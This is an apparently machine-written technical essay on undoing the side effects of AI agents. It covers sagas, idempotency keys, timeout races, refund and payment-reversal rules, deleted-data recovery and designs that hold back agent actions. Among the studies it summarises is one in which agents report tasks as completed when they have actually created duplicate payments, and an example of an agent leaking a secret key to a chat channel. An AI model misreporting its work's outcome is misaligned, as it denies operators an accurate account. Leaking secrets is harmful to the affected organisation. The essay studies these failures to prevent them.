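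Developers can recover some of the protection by marking unfinished data. A curious mind calls this a semantic lock. A program records a deposit as pending, and other programs ignore it until a later step marks it as completed. If the bank had treated the mistaken 50 euro deposit as pending, it would have refused the payment of 120 euros, and cancelling the deposit would have left 100 euros. The method works only if someone notices the mistake while the deposit is still pending.

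Sagas can also overwrite one another's changes. If one saga cancels an order while another is processing it, the second can erase the cancellation by saving its changes without rechecking the order. A version number on the order prevents this if the program rejects any save based on an outdated version. A curious mind warns that the more of these safeguards a design needs, the less likely it is that a saga was the right choice.

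All these safeguards require readers to cooperate. The shop can make its own programs respect a "pending" mark, but it has no such control over a supplier who receives an order or a customer who reads an email.

### Rollback handlers in Cloudflare Workflows

In June 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, added sagas to Workflows, its product for running multi-step programs that can resume after a crash. Cloudflare's *Rollback support now available in Workflows* explains that developers can attach a compensating action, called a rollback handler, to each step. If the workflow fails, the handlers run in reverse order of when the steps started. Despite its name, a rollback handler restores nothing by itself.

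*How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows* (Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau) uses a transfer between two banks as its example. The program debits an account at Bank A, credits one at Bank B and emails both owners. If the credit fails, a rollback handler sends a new credit to the account at Bank A.

Workflows keeps a permanent history of which steps started, which finished and what they returned. The handlers are code, and the system holds only in-memory references to them, which a crash can destroy. To restore the references, Workflows reruns the program from the beginning, but reads the saved result of each completed step instead of repeating it. Each step registers its handler again during the rerun.

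Unlike the 1987 model, Workflows also runs the failed step's handler. A database can abort a failed step completely, but a step that calls another company may fail after that company has already acted. For instance, a payment company might take the money, and the step might crash before it returns the charge's number. The handler therefore has to work even when it is unclear whether there is anything to undo.

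Compensation handlers are easy to get wrong, as the announcement's sample code shows. The debit handler sends money to Bank A without checking whether the debit took place. If Bank A had refused the debit for lack of funds, the workflow would fail, the handler would run, and the customer would receive money that had never left the account. The credit handler does nothing when the step saved no result, so a credit that went through just before a crash would stay with the recipient. Telling these cases apart depends on how repeated requests and lost replies work.

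If a handler keeps failing, Workflows stops after the configured number of attempts, skips the remaining handlers and marks the workflow as failed. Kavitha and colleagues show the code that developers previously wrote by hand, which alerts an engineer and carries on with the next compensation. Neither rule is right for every saga. Suppose both payments succeed and only the email fails. Workflows first tries to take the money back from Bank B. If the recipient has already spent it and Bank B refuses, stopping leaves a finished transfer, which is what the customers asked for. Carrying on would refund the sender for money the recipient has already spent. In the teapot order, carrying on is better, because the teapot should be released even if the refund fails.

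It would be better still if a failed email didn't set off any compensation. Under the pivot rule, once Bank B has the money, the transfer should only run forward. Workflows doesn't enforce that rule, but a developer can follow it by catching the email's error in the program, because the handlers run only when the whole workflow fails.

### What compensation can restore

A saga runs its compensations only when something fails, which is a serious limit when an agent is the source of the trouble. The shop's faulty agent met no failures between 09:00 and 09:40, because the payment company accepted all 120 wrong charges and the supplier accepted the wrong order. If each task had been a saga, the log would have shown only successes, and a system of the kind Colombo and Pace describe would have discarded the compensations as each saga ended. Staff who discover the mistake can still issue the same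 refunds, but they have to start them themselves.

How much they can then repair varies with the action.

| Result of compensating | Action | Compensation | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restoration | Reserving an item that nobody else wanted | Release it | None outside the log |
| Full restoration | Deleting a record that has a copy and that nobody looked for | Write the copy back | None outside the log |
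| Restoration with residue | Charging a card | Refund | Fees, delay, payments that the bank declined meanwhile |
| Restoration with residue | Shipping a parcel to the wrong address | Return it and ship again | Extra postage, delay |
| No restoration | Sending a message that someone has read | A correction or apology | The reader still knows what it contained |
| No restoration | Deleting data that has no copy | None | The data is gone |

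Of the shop's 466 side effects, staff can offset the 120 charges and probably the supplier order, though not completely. They cannot compensate for the 300 emails once customers have read them, and they can restore the 45 deleted records only if a copy exists. Without a copy, compensation cannot repair 345 of the 466 actions, about 74 percent, although it can return nearly all of the 4,800 euros.

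An action can also move down the table while nobody is dealing with it. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop, a customer who cancels early enough may only have to pay a fee, because the shop can still stop the shipment. After the parcel has left, the shop can do little more than apologize. The staff should therefore call the supplier before they start on the refunds, since the warehouse may already be packing the order. A refund made an hour later still returns the same 40 euros, although each hour of delay makes it more likely that the bank will decline a payment the customer could otherwise have made.

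## Idempotency, retries and actions whose outcome is unknown

A saga compensates the steps that succeeded, so it works only if it is clear which ones did. The supplier in the teapot example took 20 minutes to refuse the order, but it did reply. Suppose instead that the agent asks the payment company to charge 40 euros, the company takes the money, and the connection breaks before the reply arrives. After 30 seconds the shop's software stops waiting and reports a timeout.

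The timeout is consistent with at least three histories. The request may have been lost on the way, so nobody has paid. The charge may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Or the payment company may still be processing the request and will take the money a minute from now. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls such histories observation-equivalent because the agent sees the same thing in each. An error message can also leave the outcome unknown. *Advanced error handling*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, treats a reply with status 500 (a server fault) as indeterminate, since the request may have taken effect before the fault.

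### The two generals problem

Asking for a confirmation only shifts the uncertainty to the party that sends it. Computer scientists explain this with two generals camped on either side of an enemy city, who win only if they attack together. Their messengers have to cross a valley where the enemy may capture them. One general proposes an attack at dawn but won't move without knowing that the message arrived. The other sends a confirmation but can't be sure that it arrived.

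Sending more messages cannot guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange did, and take the shortest one. The enemy might capture its last messenger, so for the guarantee to hold, both generals must attack whether or not that message arrives. They could then leave it out, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest.

The shop's problem is easier than the generals' in that the payment company never has to learn whether its reply got through. The shop only needs the charge to happen once, so it can keep asking until it gets an answer, provided that repeating the request doesn't charge the customer again.

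### At most once or at least once

Without that condition, the caller has to choose between two risks. Sending a request only once gives at-most-once delivery, which can leave an action undone. Repeating it until an answer arrives gives at-least-once delivery, which can carry out an action several times. Temporal, a system for running multi-step programs, lets developers choose either guarantee and repeats failed steps by default, according to its *Life Without Idempotency*. Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains that the system records a step only after it returns or produces an error, so if a step does its work but the system never receives the result, the system runs it again.

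Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments of 40 euros, and 2 percent of the replies get lost after the payment has succeeded. Retrying blindly creates 200 duplicates worth 8,000 euros. (Slightly more, in fact, because 2 percent of the replies to the retries get lost too, which adds about 4 duplicates if the company retries those as well.)

Suppose that another 1 percent of the requests never arrive. The company sees 300 timeouts and can't tell the 100 missing payments from the 200 completed ones. If it never retries, it leaves 4,000 euros unpaid. If it always retries, it makes the missing payments and repeats the other 200. If the receiver could recognise a repeat, the company could retry all 300 without duplicating or omitting any payments.

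### What makes a repeat harmless

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

$$f(f(x)) = f(x)$$

Setting a customer's address to Oak Street is idempotent, but taking 40 euros from an account is not, because doing it twice lowers a balance of 200 euros to 160 and then to 120.

Even an idempotent operation can do harm if the repeat arrives late. If a request sets a customer's address to Oak Street and the customer then changes it to Elm Street, a delayed repeat of the request changes it back to Oak Street.

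An idempotency key makes a charge idempotent by giving the receiver something to remember. Let $b$ be the customer's balance and $K$ the set of keys that the payment company has already seen. A charge of 40 euros with key $k$ then works like this:

$$f_k(b, K) = \begin{cases} (b - 40,\; K \cup \{k\}) & \text{if } k \notin K \\ (b,\; K) & \text{if } k \in K \end{cases}$$

If the company still has $k$ on record, the second application changes nothing, even if other payments happened in between. Much of the trouble in practice arises when the company no longer has $k$ on record.

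### An idempotency key step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has been working on a common form for these keys. The current draft, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, dates from 22 October 2026 and is not yet a standard. Applied to the shop, it works as follows:

1. The shop's software creates the key before the first attempt and sends it along with the request. The draft recommends a random identifier long enough that nobody will produce the same one by accident.
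2. The payment company looks the key up. If the key is new, the company processes the charge normally. It may also store a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum of its contents.
3. If the same key and contents arrive after the charge has finished, the company should give a reply that fits a completed request, without charging again.
4. If they arrive while the charge is still running, the company should answer with a conflict error (status 409). The shop can then repeat the request unchanged.
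5. If the key is the same but the contents differ, for instance 45 euros instead of 40, the company should refuse the request (status 422).
6. The company decides how long it keeps keys and should publish the period.

The wording behind step 3 is new and still open for discussion. In the previous version, by Jena and Dalal (2025), the receiver returns the earlier result, whether a success or an error. The two rules differ when the first attempt failed, and Stripe uses both. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, v1, the older version of its interface, saves the first reply once processing has begun and sends it again on every repeat, even if it was a 500 error. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, the newer version reruns requests that failed or partly failed and returns an updated reply. With v1, a shop that received a 500 error learns nothing more by repeating the request and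 has to look the payment up.

Providers keep idempotency keys for very different lengths of time. Stripe keeps v1 keys for at least 24 hours and recognises v2 keys for 30 days. Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours, and Nuvei's *Idempotency support* gives fifteen minutes. Once a key has expired, reusing it can start a new payment. An agent may pause much longer than an ordinary program, for example to wait for a person's approval. If a charge times out on Friday at 17:00 and the agent resumes on Monday at 09:00, 64 hours have passed, and of these four only Stripe's v2 would be sure to recognise the key. Stripe advises v1 users who still have no answer after 24 hours to find out what happened before retrying with either the old key or a new one.

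Some services accept an idempotency key and still carry out the request twice. BookingSync, which makes holiday rental software, warned in *Version 4.19.0* (2026) that if two requests with the same key run at the same time, it processes both. An agent that gives up on a slow request after 30 seconds and repeats it would run into this problem. Jena and colleagues therefore caution that a client can't assume an unfamiliar server will respect its key.

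### When the receiver accepts no key

An agent can also check whether the charge exists before it repeats the request. Li tested how well this works in LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services (including billing, email and support tickets) that injects faults and keeps a true record of every effect. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine recent models.

When the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5 percent of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the timed-out request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models created duplicates in 56 percent of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again. When the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74 percent. No error appears in that case, so the agent has no reason to check.

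Li proves that better checking can't rule out a double payment when a request is slow. Any policy that reliably completes the payment within some time $T$ when the original request is lost must send the request again before $T$ is up. If the original is instead delayed and takes effect only after $T$, every check until then gives the same result as in the lost case. The policy therefore sends the request again, and the customer pays twice.

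Waiting works if the service documents a maximum delay, but few real services do. With the 90-second delay, software that waited two minutes before checking completed every action exactly once in 99 percent of runs. When Li drew the delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait reached only 84 percent, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

Li also found that agents duplicated about 30 percent of actions when they had an unreliable way to check whether those actions had gone through, but only 13 percent when they had no way to check. Without a check, the strongest models usually asked the simulated human operator, who always knew the answer.

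When Li let every service accept idempotency keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key created a duplicate. Both repeats with a changed key did, as did 68 percent of the 56 repeats whose first attempt had no key. The simulated services always honoured their keys, so these results measure whether agents use keys properly and provide little evidence of how reliably real companies handle them.

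When software silently retried failed requests, as many client libraries do, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. In 90 percent of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the operator often wouldn't learn of the error.

### Why language models strain the method

An idempotency key protects the customer only if the retry carries the same key as the first attempt, and models don't always reuse it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) told models that a request had timed out, gave them its original key and explained the rules. Without any distraction, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, reused the right key in 40 of 40 decisions. When the prompt also listed an invalid key under the label "Candidate recovery key", it did so in only 10 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models got all 40 right in both conditions.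 The tasks were artificial. The simplest precaution is to have the harness attach the key, so that the model never has to choose one.

A restart is harder to deal with. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends 500 dollars to Bob with a reference number that the model made up. A later step crashes, and the framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model makes the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank sees two valid payments and Bob receives 1,000 dollars. This happened in all ten test restarts.

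The harness can prevent this by saving the complete request and its key before sending it, and sending the saved copy after a crash. As with the log of the agent's actions, the operator has to store the key where a rollback can't erase it, unless the software can recompute it.

### Deriving the key from the task

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the idempotency key from the agent's name, the action type, the request contents and the time, rounded to an interval. This works when the model repeats itself exactly. If it first writes "Sorry for the delay" to a customer and after a restart writes "We apologise for the delay", the keys differ and the customer gets both emails.

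An idempotency key that doesn't depend on the model's wording stays the same when a step is retried. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the example "run-42/step-9". The method works only if step 9 is still the same action, but a restarted model may take its steps in a different order.

It is usually better to identify a payment by what it pays for. Stripe suggests deriving an idempotency key from something like a shopping cart ID. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking AI-generated workflows, includes an example in which an agent tries to pay a hotel deposit twice by giving the payment company a new key. The software rejects the second payment because both payments are for the same debt.

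| Key made from | Example | Lets a duplicate through if | Blocks a genuine action if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text from the model | A new reference number | The model writes the request again | Practically never |
| Contents and time | A hash of "refund, 40 euros, 10:00–11:00" | The model rewords the request, or the retry falls in the next hour | A customer is owed two identical refunds in one hour |
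| Run and step | "run-42/step-9" | Someone starts a new run of the same task | The restarted model does something else at step 9 |
| The debt | "order-7/payment" | The agent names the wrong order | The shop refunded order 7 and now has to charge it again |

It can be hard to notice when a receiver blocks a new action as a repeat. A receiver that checks only the idempotency key returns the old success message, and the agent carries on as if the new action had happened. A receiver that also compares the contents of the two requests reports an error instead.

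These keys don't stop a wrong first payment. Each of the shop's 120 wrong charges would have had its own valid key, and the payment company would have accepted them all. Similarly, *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) says that a key keeps a permitted action from happening twice but doesn't make a forbidden one legitimate. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) says that agents recovering from a failure may also make new mistakes, such as wrong deletions, that aren't repeats of earlier actions. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, no known controlled result shows that any one key design works across different kinds of agent task.

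### A charge that lands after its refund

Slow requests can also cause errors in a saga that never retries. Suppose the shop's agent requests the 40-euro charge for order 7 at 10:00:03 and gets no reply. At 10:00:33 the software counts the step as failed and tries to compensate. The payment company has no charge on record yet, so there is nothing to refund, and the saga ends with order 7 marked as cancelled. At 10:01:33 the original charge takes effect. The customer has paid for a cancelled order, and the shop's log contains no error. arc42 calls this a timeout race.

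When an agent doesn't know whether a charge went through, it should send the charge again with its original idempotency key until the payment company gives a definite answer, and only then decide about the refund. If the charge succeeded, the agent refunds it, and if the card was declined, there is nothing to refund. The refund needs its own key because its reply can get lost too, but that key wouldn't show whether the charge succeeded. The same method would fix the sample code in Cloudflare's announcement, which credits Bank A without knowing whether the debit took place.

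If the original request never arrived, repeating it creates a charge that the shop then has to refund, and the customer's statement shows both. The payment company could avoid this by accepting a cancellation for an idempotency key it hasn't seen yet and refusing any later charge with that key. arc42 suggests testing for this by delivering a compensation before the action it compensates.

Until an answer arrives, the log shouldn't record the charge as either done or failed. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running agents, marks such an action as unknown. After a restart, the software may ask the other company for a receipt if that company offers one, but it may not assume that nothing happened or blindly repeat the call. This caution leaves some actions for people to resolve. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) injected faults into agents' tool calls and tested a version that refused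 to mark an action as complete without saved evidence. When the fault stopped it from saving evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

Some outcomes become known only later. When Stripe tries to repair failed operations after an incident, it may create payments. It notifies the shop's server, but repeating the original v1 request still returns the saved 500 error. Stripe therefore recommends attaching the shop's own order number to each request. If a charge then appears hours after the shop cancelled the order, staff can see which customer to refund.

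## What banks, mail services and cloud providers let a user take back

Even when the shop's staff know which customer to refund, the rules of the payment company and the customer's bank determine what a refund can restore. Mail services, cloud providers and suppliers have their own rules about which actions a user can take back, and for how long.

### Card charges

When a customer pays by card, their bank first authorises the payment and blocks the money, and the merchant then captures, or collects, it. Many shops capture the money immediately, but they can usually wait up to about a week. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a merchant can cancel a payment for free before capturing it, but afterwards can only refund it, and Stripe keeps the processing fee. Stripe also keeps any currency conversion fee, according to its *Understanding fees for refunded payments*, which attributes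 much of the processing cost to banks and card networks. If the fee is 1 euro per charge, as in the teapot order, refunding the 120 wrong charges costs the shop 120 euros.

If a merchant refunds a charge soon after making it, the refund may go through as a reversal, in which case the charge disappears from the customer's statement and Stripe withholds no fee. Stripe gives no exact cutoff, so the shop can't count on this, but a refund at 09:45 has a better chance than one the next day.

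Stripe recommends that businesses with many early refunds authorise payments first and capture them later. This saves fees, and it also leaves time to cancel an agent's mistaken payments. If the shop had captured each day's payments at 18:00, its staff could have cancelled all 120 authorisations that morning, and nobody would have paid anything.

Stripe used to record a cancelled authorisation as a refund. Since the change described in *Remove refund from partial capture and payment cancellation flow* (2025), it no longer creates a refund record or updates the refunded amount. An agent that looks for a refund to confirm that the hold on the customer's money has been released will find none, and may wrongly report that the cancellation failed.

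Refunds of captured charges usually take 5 to 10 business days to reach the customer, and they can get stuck on the way:

- **The shop's balance is too low.** Stripe pays refunds from the shop's available balance, which leaves out pending amounts. The 4,800 euros from the wrong charges would probably still be pending at 09:40, so they couldn't fund their own refunds. Card refunds then wait until the shop has enough money, and refunds to other payment methods fail.
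- **The customer's bank can't process the refund**, for instance because the account has closed. The money returns to the shop, which can take up to 30 days, and the shop has to find another way to pay the customer.
- **The payment method has no refund function**, as with ordinary bank transfers. Stripe then emails the customer to ask for bank details, and the refund fails if the customer doesn't answer in time. Customers who have just received a strange email from the shop may well ignore one that asks for their account number.

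Stripe caps the total refunds on a charge at the original amount, so an agent that repeats a full refund gets an error. Repeated partial refunds can still go through. If a customer is owed 15 euros back from a 40-euro charge and the agent sends the refund twice under different idempotency keys, Stripe processes both because the 30-euro total is below the cap. Staff can cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand in Stripe's web dashboard, so an agent using Stripe's API can't correct the mistake itself.

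Customers can also dispute a charge with the bank that issued their card, usually for up to 120 days under the large card networks' rules. The bank can then take the money back from the merchant in a chargeback. The merchant can contest it with evidence, but often pays a fee for the dispute. If a customer disputes a charge while a refund is pending, the refund can fail, and Stripe recommends dealing with the dispute instead. If the payment was collected directly from a bank account, the customer may receive both the refund and the bank's credit. Telling the 120 customers promptly that their refunds are on the way would therefore save the shop money.

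### Bank transfers

The shop received the money from its wrong charges, so it needs only the payment company's permission to refund them. Money that an agent pays to the wrong account is much harder to recover because someone else now holds it.

The rules for reversing a payment differ by payment network. In the United States, banks send most payrolls and bill payments through the ACH network, whose rules come from an association called Nacha. A sender can reverse an ACH payment only under the narrow conditions in Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*. The reversal must reach the receiving bank within five banking days after the original payment settles, and it must correct one of a few errors, mainly a duplicate, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount or a wrong date.

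Nacha's list of grounds for reversing a payment covers errors in carrying out the payment, not in deciding to make it. If an agent pays a genuine invoice twice, the sender can reverse the second payment. If it pays a real supplier 4,000 dollars for a service that nobody wanted, the right amount has gone to the intended recipient, and the list gives no grounds for reversal. Many of the mistakes people worry about with agents are of this second kind.

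Reversing payments carelessly can also break Nacha's rules. The receiving bank may send back an improper reversal. Nacha can impose sanctions of up to 500,000 dollars for the worst violations, which must be wilful or reckless and involve either at least 500 payments or several payments totalling at least 500,000 dollars. An operator should check which payments qualify for reversal before telling an agent to reverse them all.

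Even a proper reversal can fail. The receiving bank doesn't have to process one and may return it for insufficient funds, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). As Increase's *ACH Reversals* explains, a reversal is an ordinary transfer rather than a special undo operation, so the other bank can return it like any other.

The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021) describes a company that paid someone twice by mistake. The company reversed one of the payments, but the recipient's bank returned the reversal because the account didn't have enough money. The company could try again, but only within the same five-banking-day window, and it had to make a reasonable attempt to notify the recipient. A sending bank can also ask for a payment back for any reason. Under Nacha's rules, the receiving bank must answer within ten banking days, but it can refuse.

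Faster payment networks give users less ability to reverse a payment. Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs mainly for large transfers between banks, doesn't allow reversals. The official commentary on the Federal Reserve's Regulation J, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), describes the credit to the receiving bank as "final and irrevocable when made." The law of mistake may still give the payer a claim to the money, but the payer has to pursue it outside the payment system.

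FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, settles payments within seconds at any hour. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), a payment is final once the service has recorded the debit and the credit. The recipient's bank then has a few seconds to make the money available. The sender's bank can request a return, normally within 60 calendar days, and the receiving bank may send back all, part or none of the money. The Federal Reserve Banks strongly recommend a reply by the end of the next business day, or within ten business days if the bank needs to investigate. At Cross River, a US bank, the system automatically rejects a return request that nobody answers in time, according to the bank's *Manage return flow*.

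RTP, the other US instant payment network, works in much the same way. Lead Bank tells its customers that neither network supports reversals and that both carry payments of up to 10 million dollars. An agent with access to either network can therefore send a large sum in seconds, and the recipient's side decides whether to return it.

European banks use SEPA Instant for instant payments in euros. The European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT Inst R-transactions* (2024) covers requests to recall a payment for reasons such as fraud, duplication, a wrong account number or a wrong amount. The recipient's bank must answer within 15 banking business days. It may answer that the recipient refuses, the account has closed, or the account holds too little to repay the full amount. If an agent pays 4,000 euros twice and the recipient has 3,500 left, the bank can reject the request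 for lack of funds, and the payer then has to contact the recipient directly.

The payer may not learn which of these happened. Data protection rules in some countries stop banks from disclosing that an account is short of money, so those banks use the code for a refusal instead. The difference affects the payer's next step, because a recipient who claims to be owed the money needs a different approach from one who has spent it.

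Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank may have to refund a customer for an unauthorised or erroneous transfer. According to the commentary on Regulation J, this duty can apply even when the bank has no right to reverse the FedNow payment. The customer then gets the money back, but the payment stands and the bank bears the loss.

### Email and public posts

The email protocol has no command for withdrawing a message once the receiving server has accepted it. The sending server can abandon a message until all of it has arrived. When the receiving server replies that it has accepted the message, it becomes responsible for delivering it or reporting that it could not. Acceptance often comes within seconds of the agent's tool call.

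Gmail's "Undo Send" works before this point. Gmail holds the message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, and "Undo" cancels the sending. The shop's agent sends through a mail provider's API instead of Gmail's compose window, so the shop would have to build such a delay itself.

A longer delay would have caught more of the emails. The agent sent 300 in 40 minutes, or 7.5 a minute. At an even pace, the queue at 09:40 would have held about 4 emails with a 30-second delay and 75 with a ten-minute delay. An hour's delay would have caught all 300, but every customer with an ordinary question would have waited an hour for a reply.

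Outlook can recall a delivered message, but normally only if the sender and recipient belong to the same organization and have their mailboxes on Microsoft's mail service. Recall is possible there because the organization controls both mailboxes and is deleting a message from its own system. The newer cloud version can remove even messages that people have read, if the administrator allows it. None of the shop's customers have mailboxes in its organization, so recall could not have retrieved any of the 300 emails.

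A public post is easier to delete than an email, but copies survive. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, other users can make personal copies of a public project, called forks, which remain after the project is deleted. Deleting a private project also deletes its private forks, which helps if an agent has shared something too widely but does harm if someone was relying on a fork as a backup.

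The npm registry, which distributes JavaScript packages, lets an author withdraw a new package within 72 hours as long as no other package depends on it. After that the conditions are stricter. Withdrawal stops new downloads but doesn't remove copies that people already have. An operator whose agent has published a password should therefore change the password before deleting the post.

### Deleted files and records

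Providers help most with undoing deletions, if the right setting was already on. A storage service with versioning turned on keeps the old copy whenever someone overwrites or deletes a file.

An ordinary delete in Amazon's storage service S3 is permanent unless the customer has turned on versioning. With versioning on, the delete only places a marker over the file, and removing the marker brings the file back. The customer pays to store the old version until they delete it or a clean-up rule they set does.

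Google Cloud Storage has a feature called soft delete, which keeps deleted files for seven days by default. Customers can extend this up to 90 days or switch it off. Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage has a similar feature that can keep deleted files for 1 to 365 days.

An agent with enough permissions can defeat all of these protections. On S3, a request that names a specific version deletes that version for good, and an agent allowed to change the settings can shorten the retention period before deleting anything. S3 has separate permissions for adding a delete marker, which hides a file without erasing it, and for deleting a version, so an operator can grant the agent only the first. This is one of the least disruptive precautions, because the agent can do the same everyday work and any file it deletes remains recoverable.

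Copies can also disappear along with the original. When a customer deletes a database on Amazon's RDS service, Amazon also deletes its automated backups unless the customer asks to keep them. Snapshots that the customer made by hand survive. Azure's soft delete protects individual files but not the storage account that contains them. Microsoft may be able to recover a deleted account within 14 days, but only under certain conditions.

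Cloud providers delay some large deletions. Amazon's key management service waits 7 to 30 days before it destroys an encryption key, because destroying it makes all data encrypted with it unreadable. Google lets users restore a deleted cloud project for 30 days, although some of its data may be deleted sooner.

Another firm's service hosted the shop's 45 customer records, so that firm's rules apply. Salesforce, for example, normally keeps deleted records in a recycle bin for 15 days, while HubSpot lets users restore them for 90 days. If the shop used either service and the agent made ordinary deletions, staff could probably restore all 45 records that morning. Salesforce also has a bulk operation that skips the recycle bin, and if the agent used that, the shop would need its own backup.

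### Orders and contracts

Contract law and the supplier's terms, rather than any technical rule, determine whether the shop can take back its order.

A purchase order is usually an offer, which becomes a contract when the supplier accepts it. Under the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, which covers many sales between businesses in different countries, a buyer can generally revoke an offer if the revocation reaches the supplier before the supplier sends an acceptance. Many suppliers' systems accept automatically within seconds, and some suppliers accept by shipping the goods. After acceptance, the buyer can cancel only if the contract allows it or the supplier agrees.

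European consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods without giving a reason, though there are exceptions, such as custom-made goods. A shop can't use this right to cancel an order from its supplier, because a business that buys for its own trade isn't a consumer.

Every US state except New York has adopted some form of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the Act, two automated systems, which it calls electronic agents, can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The Act also lets an individual escape the effect of a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must notify the other side promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what arrived, and not have benefited from it.

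A customer in Ohio who means to order one teapot from a shop's agent but types 11 may be able to back out of the order if the agent took it without a confirmation step. The customer loses this protection if the agent first asked, "You are ordering 11 teapots, is that right?", because the question gave them a chance to correct the error.

If the shop's own agent orders 11 crates from the supplier instead of one, this rule doesn't protect the shop, because the shop is a business and its agent, not an individual, made the mistake. The Act leaves such cases to the contract and the ordinary law of mistake. Courts are more willing to release a party from its own mistake if the other side knew or should have known about it. An order for 11 crates may look normal to the supplier, but an order for 11,000 probably wouldn't. The company that deploys an agent therefore carries most of the legal risk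 of the agent's errors, which seems reasonable, since the company is the party that can add checks.

### The ways back compared

The table lists what the rules permit, but it doesn't show how often attempts succeed. The rules contain no figures on this, and a bank that is free to refuse every request might still grant most of them.

| Action | Official way back | Time limit | Who decides | Residue |
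|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising a card payment | Cancel it | Until capture or expiry, usually about a week | Merchant | Blocked money for a while |
| Capturing a card payment | Refund | Best within hours; takes 5–10 business days to arrive | Merchant, if its balance covers it | Processing fee, delay |
| ACH payment with a listed error | Reversal | Five banking days after settlement | Receiving bank may return it | Any money that the recipient has spent |
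| ACH payment that was a bad decision | Request for return | Reply due within ten banking days | Receiving bank | Often the whole payment |
| Fedwire transfer | None in the payment system | None | Recipient or a court | Often the whole payment |
| FedNow payment | Return request | 60 calendar days | Receiving bank | Whatever it doesn't return |
| SEPA Instant payment | Recall request | Reply due within 15 banking business days | Recipient or the recipient's bank | Often the whole payment |
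| Email to an outsider | None after the receiving server accepts it | Only a delay before sending | Nobody | The reader knows the contents |
| Email to a colleague in Outlook | Recall | No fixed limit; best before reading | The organization's mail system | What the colleague has read |
| Deleting a stored file | Restore the old version | 7 days by default at Google; up to 365 at Azure; no fixed limit on S3 with versioning | Customer, if the setting was on | Storage costs, time without the file |
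| Deleting a hosted customer record | Restore from the recycle bin | 15 days at Salesforce, 90 at HubSpot | Customer | Time without the record |
| Ordering from a supplier | Revoke or cancel | Until acceptance, then as the contract provides | Supplier, after acceptance | Cancellation fee, delivery costs |

These rules suggest that the shop should call the supplier and then issue the refunds, since some may still go through as free reversals and Stripe's dashboard lets staff refund many payments in full at once. Staff need the agent's log to avoid refunding genuine charges from the same 40 minutes, which are in the same list. The 45 records can wait until the afternoon if the recycle bin keeps them for at least 15 days, unless the shop needs them to answer customers.

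If the records are restored, the 300 emails will be the only effect that cannot be undone. The shop may be able to restore the records because it chose a service with a recycle bin long before the agent's faulty update.

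## Experiments that compare undoing an agent's actions with holding them back

An operator can control when an agent's actions go out, even though banks and mail services decide which ones it can take back. It can let the agent act immediately and undo any mistakes found later, or hold back outward actions until the whole task has been checked. Researchers have built systems of both kinds since 2024 and have tested several on simulated services.

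### The case for acting first

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues for letting the agent act and then judging the outcome, because people find it hard to check a proposed action, especially code, and much easier to check a result. The paper compares this to judging a cake by tasting it rather than reading the recipe, but accepts that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. If a person can look at the result and undo it, the agent doesn't have to stop for approval at every step. It also gets real answers from the services it calls, which it needs for any step that depends on an earlier one.

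GoEx is a program that carries out the actions a language model chooses and tries to find an undo action for each. Developers can supply the undo actions themselves. Otherwise GoEx looks in a table of known ones and, if there is none, asks the model to write one. It then records whether the undo worked, so that the model should be wrong at most once about each kind of action. For databases and files, GoEx can test an undo action beforehand. The model sets up a small copy of the data, and GoEx runs the action and its undo on the copy and compares the contents before and after.

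A single mistake does far more harm with a payment than with a file. Patil and colleagues also say that an email can't be unsent, so for such actions they limit the damage through permissions. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but keep the agent away from the bank. GoEx does this by searching the user's request for the name of a service and releasing only that service's credentials. This would keep the shop's support agent out of the bank account, but an agent that has to send emails needs the email credentials, so GoEx would have let all 300 emails through.

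GoEx can hold actions back as well as undo them. Its safer option for databases keeps the transaction open until the user accepts the result. Patil and colleagues also suggested that services offer a "dry run", which shows what a request would do without doing it. They presented a design and a list of open questions, but no measurements.

### The case for holding back

An undo helps only if someone notices the mistake while the undo still works, and some mistakes can't be seen in any single step. *Cordon* gives the example of an agent investigating a service failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to the team's Slack channel. Reading logs and messaging the team are both normal, but together they leak the key, and deleting the message later doesn't make the key secret again. If the software holds the message until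 the end of the task, a check can trace the information from the log to the summary to the message.

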